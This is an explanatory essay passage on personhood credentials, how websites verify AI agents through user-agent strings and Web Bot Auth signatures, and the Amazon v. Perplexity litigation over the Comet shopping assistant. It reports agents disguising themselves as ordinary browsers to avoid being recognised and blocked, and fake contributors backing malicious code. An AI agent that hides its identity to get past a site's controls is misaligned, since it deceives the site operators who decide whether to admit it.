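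Exclusion may be the harder problem, since about 850 million people have no official identity document and about 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Adler and colleagues suggest allowing several kinds of issuer, providing fallback procedures for people whose circumstances change, and making credentials optional for basic services. They add that credentials could reach some people that existing digital identity systems miss.

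Making credentials optional protects people less than it seems to, however. Suppose a fifth of strangers are impostors and none of them has a credential. If 5% of humans have one, a stranger without a credential is an impostor with a probability of

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 20.8%

which is hardly different from before. If 90% of humans have one, the probability rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%

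With the stakes used earlier, a receiver with a d′ of 2 would then accept only 40% of the humans without credentials, instead of 81%, even though those humans have done nothing differently and no rule forces anybody to enrol. Adler and colleagues describe this effect, which economists call unraveling, as a useful way to expose untrustworthy AI agents. It would affect refugees and people who don't trust the issuer in the same way.

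Issuers and large platforms would also gain power. A government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a platform could make a ban permanent, since the banned person couldn't return with a new account. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. The proposed safeguards are independent audits, open-source software, democratic oversight and competition between issuers. But each additional issuer that a site accepts gives every dishonest person one more account to lend.

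### How a website checks an agent

An honest agent needs to show which company runs it and whom it acts for, but it doesn't need to prove that it is human. Browsers and bots have long identified themselves to websites with a user-agent string, a line of text naming the software. Any program can put any name there, so the string is reliable only if the program's operator is honest.

A newer method, Web Bot Auth, adds a signature. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key at its own web address. Whenever the agent requests a page, it signs details of the request, including the site it is visiting and an expiry time, and says where to find the key. The website fetches the key and checks the signature, then decides whether to let the agent in. An impostor can't reuse a copied signature at another site or after it expires. OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in 2025.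 Cloudflare checks such signatures for the sites it protects, and Amazon's cloud business also supports the method.

The signature identifies the company but not the customer, and it can't show that a real person asked for the purchase. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could carry proof that it acts for someone with a personhood credential. If the agent misbehaved, the site could suspend that person's right to send agents without knowing their name. The site could also detect when one bidder was using several agents to place fake low offers at an auction. A bank would need more, because it has to know which customer the agent represents.

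### Amazon against Perplexity

Signing works only if companies want websites to recognise their agents, and Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity shows why they might not. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its user. In October 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and identify its agents openly. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer has the customer's permission to be on the site. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity also declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

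Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and California laws against computer hacking. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping assistant out of Amazon's store, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order within days, Bloomberg Law reported in *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on 4 August.

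The decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers reply with instructions such as where to click. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The hacking law punishes whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

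The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and the outcome might differ for an agent that contacted Amazon from its maker's servers. The case went back to the district court (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left its decision in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

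Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). On the evening of 20 September, it started blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords.

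The contract claim may be stronger, because the Ninth Circuit said Amazon could still enforce its terms of service. Ropes & Gray point to an earlier dispute in which LinkedIn failed to stop a data company, hiQ, under the hacking law. LinkedIn later won $500,000 and a permanent ban because hiQ had broken the site's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles.

Comet's users know they are using an assistant, so no shopper is deceived. The receiver is Amazon, which wants to recognise agents partly so that it can refuse them. Constantin reports that Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, a commercial grievance that has little to do with fraud.

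An agent that identifies itself at Amazon loses access, so h, the loss from signaling honestly, is high. Cloudflare's blocking tools had a similar effect when they stopped only Manus, the agent that gave its name. If sites use signatures mainly to turn agents away, developers will keep making agents that imitate human shoppers. Amazon is trying to raise f, the penalty for hiding. A site could also lower h by giving signed agents a benefit, such as reliable access to prices and stock.

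### Asking who is accountable instead

Some people think receivers should ask who is accountable for a message and whether it is true, rather than whether the sender is human. Human scammers also lie, and honest people increasingly write with AI, so a personhood check can let scammers through and cast doubt on honest people. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning partly resembles this view, because the court focused on the person using the tool rather than the tool itself.

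For many transactions, this is enough. A shopper buying a kettle from a sales bot needs the right price and a company that gives refunds. Someone who sees a video of a prime minister recommending an investment should check the investment, whoever made the video. If nobody can trace the sender, a deposit can replace a name, because the receiver keeps the money if the sender cheats.

Adler and colleagues observe that a victim can sue the person behind an agent only if the victim can identify that person, which a personhood credential alone doesn't make possible. Anonymous proof of personhood therefore conflicts with legal accountability, and a service may have to choose between them. A forum for political dissidents should choose anonymity, while a marketplace for used cars should probably choose accountability.

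Checking every claim also takes time. An employer with 63 applications can test the best few, but if applications take almost no effort to send, there can be too many to read. Limiting how many each person can send keeps the number manageable, but it requires a way to tell people apart.

In other cases the receiver wants to know whether the sender is human. A survey of public opinion is worthless if programs filled it in, even if every answer is plausible and a named company takes responsibility for them. A person on a dating app is looking for a human being, and even a truthful, fully insured AI would not meet that need. In the AISI case, the maintainer could have judged the malicious code by reading it, but the fake contributors' support for it would have mattered only if they had been separate people.
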